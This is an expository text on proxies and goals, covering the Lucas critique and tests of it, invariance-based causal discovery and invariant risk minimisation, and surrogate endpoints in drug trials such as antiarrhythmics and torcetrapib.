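In the decades before Lucas wrote, economists had found that inflation and output tended to rise together, and many models implied that a government could permanently raise output by permanently raising inflation. Here, inflation is the proxy and output is the goal.

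Lucas explained the correlation by what sellers can observe. A seller sees the price in his own market but not the general price level. When his price rises, his product may have become more valuable compared with others, and then he should produce more. Or all prices may have risen, and then he has no reason to. Since he cannot tell, he assumes some of each and produces a little more. Inflation he expected does not raise his output, because he has already allowed for it.

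A simple version of the resulting equation is

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for decades, with some variation from year to year, and everyone expects 2%. In years with 3% inflation the gap was 0.5, and in years with 1% it was −0.5. A line through these data has a slope of 0.5, and extending it to 6% inflation gives a gap of 2 points. But once people expect 6%, the gap is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0. The government has 6% inflation and the same output as before.

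The path to that result depends on how fast people learn. In the table, they start by expecting 2%, and each year they move their forecast halfway to the inflation that occurred.

| Year | Expected inflation, if actual inflation stays at 6% | Output gap | Expected inflation, if the government keeps the gap at 2 | Inflation this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 1 | 4% | 8% |
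| 3 | 5% | 0.5 | 6% | 10% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.25 | 8% | 12% |

In the first year the old line is exactly right, which makes the mistake hard to notice. Lucas remarked that the inflation–output curves of his time had roughly forecast the initial phase of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift that followed. The last two columns probably make the government's results look better than they would be, because people whose forecasts were 4 points too low every year would eventually change how they forecast. If they understood the new policy in advance and believed it, the gap would be zero from the start.

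To test whether permanently higher inflation raises output, economists had estimated the effects of current and past inflation on output and added up the coefficients. Lucas showed why this test fails. Suppose that half of any change in inflation usually persists into the next year, and that people know this. The fitted coefficients are then 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.25 on last year's. Their sum, 0.25, looks like a lasting gain in output for each extra point of inflation, although the true lasting gain is zero.

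Policy can change the slope as well. In Lucas's model the slope is proportional to the share of a surprise price rise that sellers put down to their own product:

share = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here τ² is the variance of prices in single markets around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, the share is one half. If an erratic policy then triples σ², the share falls to one quarter, so a slope of 0.5 becomes 0.25. Sellers who have seen many general price rises respond less to the next one.

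### Where expectations belong in the graph

The causal graph for the example has two routes from the policy rule to output:

policy rule → inflation → output gap
policy rule → expected inflation → output gap

A surprise burst of 6% inflation in a single year corresponds to do(inflation = 6). It doesn't change the rule or people's expectations, so the gap is 2. A new rule that aims at 6% every year raises both inflation and expected inflation. Higher inflation adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 points to the gap and higher expected inflation subtracts 2, so the gap is 0.

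This resembles the shared-cause failure in that the policy rule influences both the proxy and the goal, and a pattern found while the rule stayed the same is a poor guide to what happens when the rule changes. But in the classroom example, where a student sat had no effect on her marks. Inflation does affect output, and 0.5 is the correct size of the effect as long as expectations don't change. The policymaker's error is to use the effect of surprise inflation to predict the effect of a policy rule. This is closer to the nail factory's error, where changing the mould affected the value of the nails in a way that didn't depend on how many were made.

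Adjusting for expectations in the old data would not help either. Everyone expected 2% inflation in every year on record, so the data contain no year in which people expected 6%, just as the clinic's records contained no young patient on treatment 0.

When the graph includes expectations, all its equations still hold after the policy rule changes. The shorter equation that omits expectations stops holding, and it lacks what Wang and colleagues called autonomy, an idea that goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Lucas proposed a similar repair. He replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule, and told economists to estimate how θ depends on λ. He thought this was feasible only for rules that the public understands. If a government acts case by case with no announced pattern, outsiders cannot know what people expect, so they cannot predict what people will do. Governments that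 want to forecast how citizens will respond must therefore tell them what the policy is.

### Whether estimated relations break when policy changes

The critique implies that when a government changes its policy rule, equations that leave out expectations should change at about the same time. Economists usually test this using super-exogeneity, which Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined in *Exogeneity* (1983). An economist builds one model of how the policy variable x is determined and another of how the outcome y depends on x. The variable x is super-exogenous if the second model stays the same when the first one changes.

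Suppose inflation averaged 2% for twenty years and then 6% for the next twenty, and people expected those rates. The fitted line is gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1 in the first period and gap = 0.5 × inflation − 3 in the second. The intercept changes when the policy changes, so inflation is not super-exogenous for output. If the line had stayed the same, the economist would have had some evidence that the critique did not apply to this relation.

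Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, says that the 1983 definition is ambiguous, partly because it does not specify what kinds of change the relation must survive. He proposes replacing it with P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x), which means that x and y are not confounded. The inflation example suggests that this condition is too weak for Lucas's purpose. The equation holds within the first twenty years, because surprise inflation of 6% has the same effect on output whether it arises by chance or someone sets it, but the fitted line shifts when the rule changes.

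Early reviews of the tests went against Lucas. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article that a large citation index listed as citing his paper and recorded the evidence each gave. They found "virtually no evidence" in support of the critique. Tests of super-exogeneity contradicted it for UK money demand and many other relations. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found that the apparent support disappears once one discounts studies with questionable models.

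Later work raised doubts about the tests. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, used a model economy in which the critique matters a good deal, and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect this in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a more specific fault. They simulated an economy in which only policy changes. The central bank at first responds weakly to inflation and then strongly, as the US Federal Reserve did from around 1980. Each of the 20,000 runs produced 82 quarters of data under the weak policy and 61 under the strong one, about as many as economists have for the United States.

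The standard test detected the resulting change in the output and inflation equations at most 10% of the time, compared with a false alarm rate of 5% when nothing has changed. It usually missed the change because it assumes that the variance of the errors in these equations is constant, whereas the stronger policy also made the economy calmer and cut that variance by more than half. When Lubik and Surico allowed for the drop, the detection rate rose about fivefold, which made it good for the inflation equation but still unsatisfactory for output. The correction mattered less in simulations of a milder policy change, which did not calm the economy as much.

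These rates greatly reduce the weight of the earlier reviews. If a test finds no change 95% of the time when a relation is stable, and at least 90% of the time when it has changed, then a negative result is very weak evidence of stability. Even ten independent negative results would favour stability by a factor of only about 1.7. These figures come from one simulated economy, and tests of other relations, such as the demand for money, may have been more sensitive. But when Lubik and Surico applied the corrected test to actual US data, it overturned the earlier finding that the equations had remained stable.

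Some relations may also change too little to matter, because people may not notice a small policy change or may not think it worth responding to. The critique shows that an estimated relation can fail when policy changes, but the size of the failure varies from case to case.

### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

Lucas's followers responded by building models of how people make decisions, which can be re-solved under any policy. The models' predictions are only as accurate as their assumptions about behaviour. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows that some questions about new rules can be answered without such a model. The method uses *policy shocks*, occasions when a central bank departed from its usual rule or announced that it would.

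In a made-up two-year case, an oil shock hits and the central bank follows its usual rule, raising interest rates by 1 point this year and 1 point next year. Output this year falls by 3.5%. An economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank's rule had been not to react to oil shocks. From past shocks, she has estimated that a surprise 1-point rise lowers output by 1% in the same year, and that news that rates will rise by 1 point next year lowers it by 0.5% this year.

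| | Change in rate this year | Change people expect next year | Output this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | +1 | +1 | −3.5% |
| Surprise cut this year | 0 | +1 | −2.5% |
| Surprise cut, with news of a cut next year | 0 | 0 | −2% |

An older method, by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, corresponds to the middle row. It cancels this year's rise with one surprise this year and next year's rise with another surprise next year. Interest rates follow the new rule, but people never expect them to, so Lucas's objection applies to the answer of −2.5%. McKay and Wolf combine several shocks at the start, as in the bottom row, so that people both expect and experience the new path of rates. They prove that, under two assumptions, the result equals the true effect of the new rule.

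One assumption is that policy affects people only through the path of interest rates they expect, whatever the reason for that path. This fails when people draw other conclusions from the central bank's actions, for instance that it knows something they do not. It also fails in models like Lucas's own, where the rule affects how sellers interpret the prices they see. The other assumption is linearity, meaning that doubling a shock doubles its effect and that effects are the same in good times and bad. McKay and Wolf rely on it to compare ways of responding to disturbances around a stable average. They warn that the method is poorly suited to changes in the average itself, such as a new inflation target. The method therefore does not cover the move from 2% to 6% inflation.

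To give an exact answer, the method also needs evidence on a separate shock for every future period that matters, and economists have identified only a few distinct kinds. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of known shocks that comes closest to the new rule. Using two well-known series of monetary shocks, they estimated how the US economy would respond to a fall in the productivity of investment under five alternative rules. They could reproduce four of the rules quite accurately, but not the fifth, which holds the interest rate constant.

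Nearly all the available shocks moved interest rates only briefly, so the data provide little evidence about lasting changes. In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) fill this gap with models of behaviour, which they require to match the evidence on brief changes. For two historical questions, including how the recession after 2008 would have gone if interest rates could have fallen well below zero, adding the models hardly changed the answers obtained from the data alone.

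The third question was what the Federal Reserve could have done about inflation after the summer of 2021. Caravello and colleagues' statistical projections for that date pointed to lasting inflation, so the effects of interest rates far in the future mattered. In standard models, announcements about future rates would have reduced inflation at once, with little or no loss of output in the short run. In models where the firms that set prices give less weight to the distant future, the same announcements would have achieved very little. Both kinds of model fit the evidence on brief changes, so Caravello and colleagues could not use it to choose between them.

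## Invariance under intervention as the test of a lever

The evidence on brief changes in interest rates did not show what lasting changes would do, because a relation can hold under one kind of intervention and fail under another. This suggests testing any proposed lever by checking whether the relation behind it is invariant under the planned interventions, meaning that it still holds when they are made. Only then can someone use the relation for control. In the inflation example, the slope of 0.5 holds under a surprise that lasts one year but not under a new policy rule, so a policymaker could use it to plan the surprise but not the rule.

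### Autonomy and range

Economists call this property autonomy, a term that Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, took from his teacher Ragnar Frisch. Haavelmo imagined testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would yield an accurate relation between how far the driver presses the accelerator and the car's top speed, which a driver could use to reach any chosen speed. But the relation would fail if a working part of the car changed, and presumably on a hill too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because each describes one part of the car regardless of what happens in the others.

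The weakness arises because the relation between pedal and speed combines two others. Suppose each centimetre of pedal produces 2 units of engine power, and each unit of power produces 10 km/h on the flat, so each centimetre produces 20 km/h. On a hill that halves the speed from each unit of power, each centimetre produces only 10 km/h, though it still produces 2 units of power. Haavelmo called a combined relation like this *confluent* and pointed out that it is never more autonomous than the relations it is derived from.

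He also defined degrees of autonomy by assigning each structure that the system might plausibly have a weight for its importance or credibility. A relation is more autonomous the larger the total weight of the structures in which it holds. If a car had ten equally weighted conditions, a relation that held in nine would be more autonomous than one that held in two. Someone has to choose the structures and the weights, so a relation is autonomous only with respect to a particular range of changes.

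The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on the same property in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, a relation between X and G is causal if it continues to hold under at least some, though not necessarily all, interventions that change X. For example, the force on a spring is proportional to how far someone stretches it, until it stretches so far that it deforms. Invariance therefore has a range, and one relation can be more invariant than another. By this standard, the accelerator is a cause of the car's speed, even though the relation has low autonomy, but the barometer's needle is not a cause of the weather.

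### Changing one mechanism at a time

The do-operator relies on modularity, the assumption that someone can change one mechanism while the others stay the same. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that many ordinary machines are not modular. Her best-known example is the carburettor, which mixes petrol and air in older engines. Several equations describe the flow through it, and their coefficients depend on the shape of the same chamber. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one equation changes others too. Each equation still seems to describe a real causal relation, so Cartwright concluded that modularity is not a general feature of causation.

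Woodward and Daniel Hausman replied that distinct mechanisms can by their nature be disrupted separately. If disrupting one without the other is impossible even in principle, there is only one mechanism, and a model that lists two is wrong. An engineer could also lower the petrol level in the chamber by draining it through an extra tube, without changing the chamber's shape. It can therefore be possible to intervene on a variable without being able to intervene on the coefficients.

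The reply saves modularity partly by definition, and someone with a particular lever can't rely on it. Hausman and Woodward may be right that some possible intervention would leave the other mechanisms unchanged, but the only intervention available to the engineer may be one that reshapes the chamber. The nail factory's manager had the same problem, because changing the mould to get more nails also changed their size.

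Modularity also suggests a way to tell causes from effects. If a change in the world alters only one mechanism, a model whose parts match the mechanisms should have only one part to relearn. Yoshua Bengio and others therefore conjectured that the correct causal model adapts fastest to new data. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) examined this conjecture for one cause and one effect in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. If each variable can take 20 values, a change in how the cause arises requires new values for 20 parameters in the causal model, against 420 in a model that treats the effect as the cause. The causal model did adapt faster after this kind of change. But when the intervention was on the effect, both models had many parameters to relearn and the reversed one was sometimes faster, so speed of adaptation is fallible evidence about which variable is the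 cause.

### Finding causes by comparing environments

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned invariance into a procedure for finding the direct causes of a goal. The procedure uses data from several environments, such as different places, periods or experimental conditions.

1. For every subset of the candidate predictors, including the empty one, predict the goal from that subset.
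2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in all environments, and discard the subset if they are not.
3. Report only the predictors that appear in every surviving subset.

Suppose some farms record their irrigation (W), their harvest (G) and the number of lorries they hire to carry the harvest (L), each as a difference from its average. The true equations are G = W + noise and L = G + noise. In group A, irrigation and both noise terms have variance 1. Group B has an erratic water supply, which raises the variance of irrigation to 3. Group C has unreliable lorry firms, which raise the variance of the noise in L to 3.

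| Predictors of the harvest | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (variance of G) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Irrigation (slope) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lorries (slope) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Irrigation and lorries (slopes) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

Only the second row is the same in every group, and its error variance is always 1, so with enough data the procedure identifies irrigation as the cause. With only groups A and B, the last row would also survive, but the procedure would still exclude lorries because they are not in both surviving subsets. With only groups A and C, the harvest has the same distribution in both groups, so the empty subset survives and the procedure identifies no causes.

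Lorries are still useful for prediction. In group A, adding the number of lorries to irrigation as a predictor cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.5. In the fitted equation, each extra lorry raises the predicted harvest by half a unit, but hiring more lorries would not increase a farmer's actual harvest.

Peters and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which biologists disabled genes one at a time. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, although none of them disabled that gene. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The second gene was therefore a plausible cause of the first gene's activity, and the procedure would report it unless a set of genes without it also passed the test.

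### What the guarantee assumes

If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the procedure reports only true causes with probability at least 95%. This is because the report contains only predictors common to all surviving subsets, so it can include a false cause only if the test rejects the true set of causes. The guarantee holds even if no one knows which variables the environments disturbed. However, the procedure may miss some causes or report none at all. In linear models with normally distributed noise, a separate intervention on each variable other than the goal is enough to identify all the direct causes, given unlimited data.

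The guarantee holds only if the true causes have the same relation to the goal in every environment, which rules out interventions on the goal itself. Peters and colleagues also assume, in the main version, that no hidden variable influences both the goal and its causes.

The barometer shows how a hidden cause can make the method give a wrong answer. Suppose pressure is unrecorded and has variance 1 in one region and 4 in another. The weather is pressure plus noise of variance 1, and the needle shows pressure with an error of variance 0.01. The slope of weather on needle is then 0.990 in the first region and 0.998 in the second. Detecting that difference would take something like a hundred thousand readings from each region. With fewer, the needle would usually pass the invariance test, while the empty subset would fail because the weather is more variable in one region. The procedure would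 then report the needle as a cause. Adding data from a region where people moved needles by hand would expose the mistake.

Peters and colleagues have an extension for hidden causes, but it works only if the environments don't affect the hidden variable, and here that variable, pressure, differs between them. The method can also reject a real lever. If irrigation adds 1 unit of harvest in dry districts and 0.2 in wet ones, its slope varies and it fails the test unless the analyst also models rainfall.

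Computation also limits the search for invariant predictors, since twenty candidates have more than a million subsets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that finding invariant solutions is NP-hard even in linear models, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. The paper also proposes a faster estimator that recovers the causal coefficients under additional assumptions.

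### Invariant features in images

Searching through subsets is impractical for photographs, which have hundreds of thousands of pixels, none of them a meaningful cause by itself. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed training a neural network to find invariant features instead. Its motivating example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not a reliable feature.

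They also dropped the requirement that errors have the same distribution in every environment. In their example, a cause X₁ produces Y, and Y produces X₂. The noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so invariant causal prediction would reject even the true cause. But the slope of Y on X₁ is 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other, and gives X₁ almost no weight.

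Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a network into a part Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier w, which uses them. Training looks for the smallest total error among features for which one and the same w is the best classifier in every environment. This is too hard to solve directly, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Rₑ is the error in environment e, Φ now stands for the whole network's output, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If moving w slightly away from 1 would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative for that environment is not zero, which adds a penalty. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

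The best-known experiment uses images of handwritten digits. The experimenters labelled each image by whether its digit was below 5, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Colour is thus an effect of the label.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
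|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The network trained in the ordinary way, by minimising total error on the pooled data, relied mainly on colour, which was the better predictor until the correlation reversed. The network trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was less accurate in training, but after the reversal its accuracy was within about six percentage points of that of a network that never saw colour.

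### Why invariant training disappointed

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs many environments. In their linear model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while others have a relation that varies between environments. The best solution to the IRM problem uses only the fixed features if there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise, it relies on varying features and has a lower training error than the predictor IRM is meant to find.

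The reason is that unstable features can combine into something that looks stable. Suppose that in one country, cow photographs are on average 3 units greener and 1 unit brighter than camel photographs, and in another they are 1 unit greener and 3 units brighter. The sum of greenness and brightness differs by 4 in both countries, so a classifier based on the sum appears invariant if the noise is equal. In a new country where cow photographs are 2 units less green and 2 units less bright than camel photographs, it would mistake most cows for camels. A third training country, where cow photographs were 2 units greener and equally bright, would have ruled out the sum and every other weighting of the two features. But photographs can have thousands of such features, and few datasets have the thousands of environments that could be needed to rule out every weighting of them.

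For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses the fixed features close to the training data and all the features everywhere else. It incurs almost no penalty, yet in sufficiently different environments it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and its accuracy falls almost to zero if the correlations reverse. They proved that such a predictor exists, but not how often training would produce one.

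Experiments on coloured digits also gave less encouraging results than the original. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the IRM code on a variant of the task and found no improvement over ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of colour and digit, so that colour was the stable feature. The abstract problem is the same, but the practical version of IRM failed most visibly on this swapped version.

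Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ran the broadest comparison. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built a test suite called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets, each time holding back one environment for testing. Every method has settings to choose, such as IRM's λ, and they compared three ways of choosing them.

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven datasets: ordinary | All seven datasets: IRM |
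|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The coloured-digit figures differ from the original ones because they average over all three choices of test environment. IRM had a large advantage on this task only when the experimenters tuned it on data from the test environment. The penalty can evidently work at the right strength, but the experimenters needed that data to find it, and a user facing a new environment doesn't have such data.

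The averages over all seven datasets are weaker evidence against IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other six, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Those datasets may so contain few of the misleading correlations that IRM was supposed to remove.

Later work has mostly confirmed the problem and tried to fix it. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) proved that a network's penalty can't exceed a fixed multiple of its training error. A network large enough to fit the training data almost perfectly therefore incurs almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. They propose extending the penalty to imagined environments that exaggerate the differences between the real ones. This method beat other versions of IRM in their tests. *Partial Transportability for Domain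 Generalization* (2025) still describes IRM as generalising poorly in both theory and experiment.

Using the right feature can still improve accuracy greatly. In a two-feature version of the digit task in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour matched the label 98% of the time in training and 2% in testing. A predictor trained in the ordinary way fell to 14% accuracy, while one restricted to shape stayed near 85%. But the experimenters had done the hard part by specifying in advance which feature was causal.

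Some data from the new environment, where the classifier will be used, can help. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that uses a few unlabelled examples from that environment. It improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and by 6.6% on coloured digits. Most established methods in the same comparison did poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training.

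### Interventions that nobody has tried

All these methods look for relations that have stayed the same so far. Haavelmo distinguished this persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occurred, from autonomy, which is about whether a relation would hold under changes that could occur. He also distinguished a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. A factor that would matter greatly if it changed may have had no influence in the data because it never changed, as with people's expectations under a single policy rule.

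The definitions in the theory of IRM impose the same limit. When Arjovsky and colleagues write of invariance across all environments, they include only interventions that do not change the goal's average value given its direct causes. Their theorem about linear models can extend a relation from a few environments to all others of this kind, but it does not establish that a planned intervention is of this kind, so that must be assumed.

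Suppose irrigation on the farms above always stayed within 5 units of its average, and each unit added one unit of harvest in all three groups. A plan to add 20 units everywhere could waterlog the soil and kill the crop. Records from more farms within the old range would not reveal the danger. Haavelmo called constructing autonomous relations an art and thought it required intuition and factual knowledge. The relevant fact here is that roots need air, which a farmer can know without having flooded a field.

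## Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Drug trials can test whether moving a proxy moves the goal. Doctors want patients to live longer or feel better (G), but showing that a drug achieves this can take thousands of patients and several years. A blood test or scan gives a result within weeks. Researchers call such a measure (M) a *surrogate endpoint* when it stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. Large trials often record both M and G, and because they assign the drug at random, the differences between the groups estimate the drug's effect on each.

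### Two drugs that moved the proxy

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Hospitals began monitoring extra beats in the late 1960s. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors then treated them for two decades without trial evidence that treatment helped.

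The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the practice in patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried up to three drugs on each of 2,309 recruits. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them, and only these patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, so the drugs could change the proxy in everyone being compared.

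The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, in the final count after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

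Extra beats may be partly a marker of heart disease. If damaged heart muscle caused both the beats and the deaths, and the drugs only suppressed the beats, the two groups would have died at the same rate. The excess deaths suggest that the drugs also affected survival in some other way, though the investigators could not identify it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions.

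The second case is HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) compared torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, with atorvastatin alone. The figures in the table come from the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010).

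| | With torcetrapib | Atorvastatin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,533 | 7,534 |
| Change in HDL after a year (mg/dL) | +34.2 | +0.5 |
| Change in LDL after a year (mg/dL) | −21.5 | +0.9 |
| Change in systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | +5.4 | +0.9 |
| Major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Death from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |

In patients taking torcetrapib, HDL rose by 72% and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, fell by 25%, as doctors wanted. Yet the trial ended early, after a median of 550 days, because of the extra deaths and cardiovascular events. The drug also raised blood pressure, but that may not explain the deaths, because patients on torcetrapib whose pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often (0.9%) than the others on the drug (1.5%).

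Barter and colleagues found signs that torcetrapib had effects unrelated to CETP, but they could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. After the trial, it was still possible that HDL protects the heart and torcetrapib did damage in some other way, or that raising HDL achieves nothing.

### What genes reveal about HDL

*Mendelian randomisation* uses inheritance as a natural experiment. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives, so a variant that raises HDL in effect assigns some people a higher level for life at random. If HDL prevents heart attacks, carriers of the variant should have fewer of them. This inference requires that the variant affect heart attacks only through HDL. Otherwise, as *Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* points out, an effect on disease could come from something else the variant does.

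Each additional standard deviation of HDL is associated with odds of a heart attack 0.62 times as high. If this correlation were entirely causal, a genetic variant that raises HDL by 0.3 standard deviations would make carriers' odds 0.62^0.3 ≈ 0.87 times those of other people.

Benjamin Voight and colleagues expected that same figure, 0.87, for a variant of the gene *LIPG* that 2.6% of people carry. *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* describes their comparison of 20,913 people who had had heart attacks with 95,407 who had not. The ratio was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.11. They also combined 14 common variants into a genetic score for HDL. *CANHEART* sets the result beside the one for LDL:

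| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio from observation | Odds ratio from genetic scores |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
| LDL | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |

For LDL, the genetic estimate is larger than the observed one, perhaps because genes act over a lifetime. For HDL, the interval around the genetic estimate excludes the observed 0.62 but does not rule out a modest benefit. Voight and colleagues concluded that HDL itself does not prevent heart attacks.

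Later data weakened the half of Voight and colleagues' case that rested on the *LIPG* variant. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* reported an odds ratio of 0.90 (0.86–0.95) for the same variant in 122,733 people with coronary disease and 424,528 without. That is compatible with the 0.87 that Voight and colleagues had expected but did not find. But the variant weakens an enzyme that breaks down fats in HDL particles, so it may change how well the particles work as well as how many there are. A drug against this enzyme might therefore prevent heart attacks even if raising HDL in other ways does not.

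*CANHEART* notes that other CETP inhibitors and niacin also raised HDL in trials without improving patients' health. In 2017, however, the REVEAL trial found that the CETP inhibitor anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by 9%. The drug also lowered LDL and similar particles, which could account for a reduction of about that size.

### A surrogate that has held across drug classes

The evidence for LDL is much stronger. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 trials of statins with about 170,000 participants and found that each reduction of 38.7 mg/dL in LDL lowered the rate of major vascular events by about 22%. Silverman and colleagues (2016) compared types of treatment across 49 trials with 312,175 participants. The same reduction lowered the rate by 23% with statins and by 25% with other treatments that also help cells clear LDL from the blood.

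This kind of meta-analysis is the usual way to validate a surrogate. For each trial, researchers calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, then plot both as a single point. If the points lie close to a straight line, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome. The line should also pass near the origin, so that a drug with no effect on the surrogate has none on the outcome.

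Within one trial, patients with low LDL may also smoke less or take their pills more reliably. Comparing whole trials avoids this problem because each point in the meta-analysis compares two randomly assigned groups. But the drugs' effects on LDL were not randomly assigned, so the line across trials is still a correlation, and a new drug may fall far from it.

Torcetrapib lowered LDL by 22.4 mg/dL relative to atorvastatin alone. At the pooled figure of 22% fewer events per 38.7 mg/dL, that reduction should give a relative event rate of 0.78^(22.4/38.7) = 0.87, or about 13% fewer events. (The true benefit over 550 days would probably be smaller, since LDL does its damage slowly.) Instead, patients taking torcetrapib in the trial had 25% more events. Even if LDL causes heart attacks and lowering it generally helps, a drug that lowers it can still be unsafe.

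### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice asked in 1989 when a surrogate could replace the outcome in a trial. He required that a valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, in which A is the treatment:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
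3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the prediction: P(g | m, a) = P(g | m).

The fourth condition seems to require that the drug work only through the surrogate. But it is a statement about seeing, in Pearl's terms, and a shared cause can make it misleading. Let A be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, decided by coin flip, and let X be a patient's general health:

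M = A + X
G = bM + cX + dA + noise

Here b is the surrogate's effect on the outcome, c is the effect of general health, and d is the effect the drug has by other routes. Since X = M − A, the average G of patients with given values of M and A is

(b + c)M + (d − c)A

The fourth condition holds whenever d = c. If b = 0 and c = d = 1, the surrogate has no effect on the outcome but still meets all four conditions. In that case, a second drug that raised M by the same amount and had no other effect would not help patients. If b = c = 1 and d = 0, the drug works entirely through the surrogate, but the surrogate fails the fourth condition.

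M has two causes, the drug and general health, so if a treated and an untreated patient have the same M, the treated one must have been less healthy to begin with. Checking Prentice's conditions also requires data on the outcome, so a researcher can check them only for a drug whose effect on patients is already known. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) also mentions that a surrogate can meet Prentice's criterion even though some treatment affects the outcome without affecting the surrogate.

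### The surrogate paradox

A drug can harm patients even when it raises a surrogate that benefits them. Chen, Geng and Jia described this *surrogate paradox* in 2007, and experimenters have since tested AI agents in situations where it arises. The drug may have a harmful side effect that outweighs the benefit, but the paradox can also occur when the drug has no side effects.

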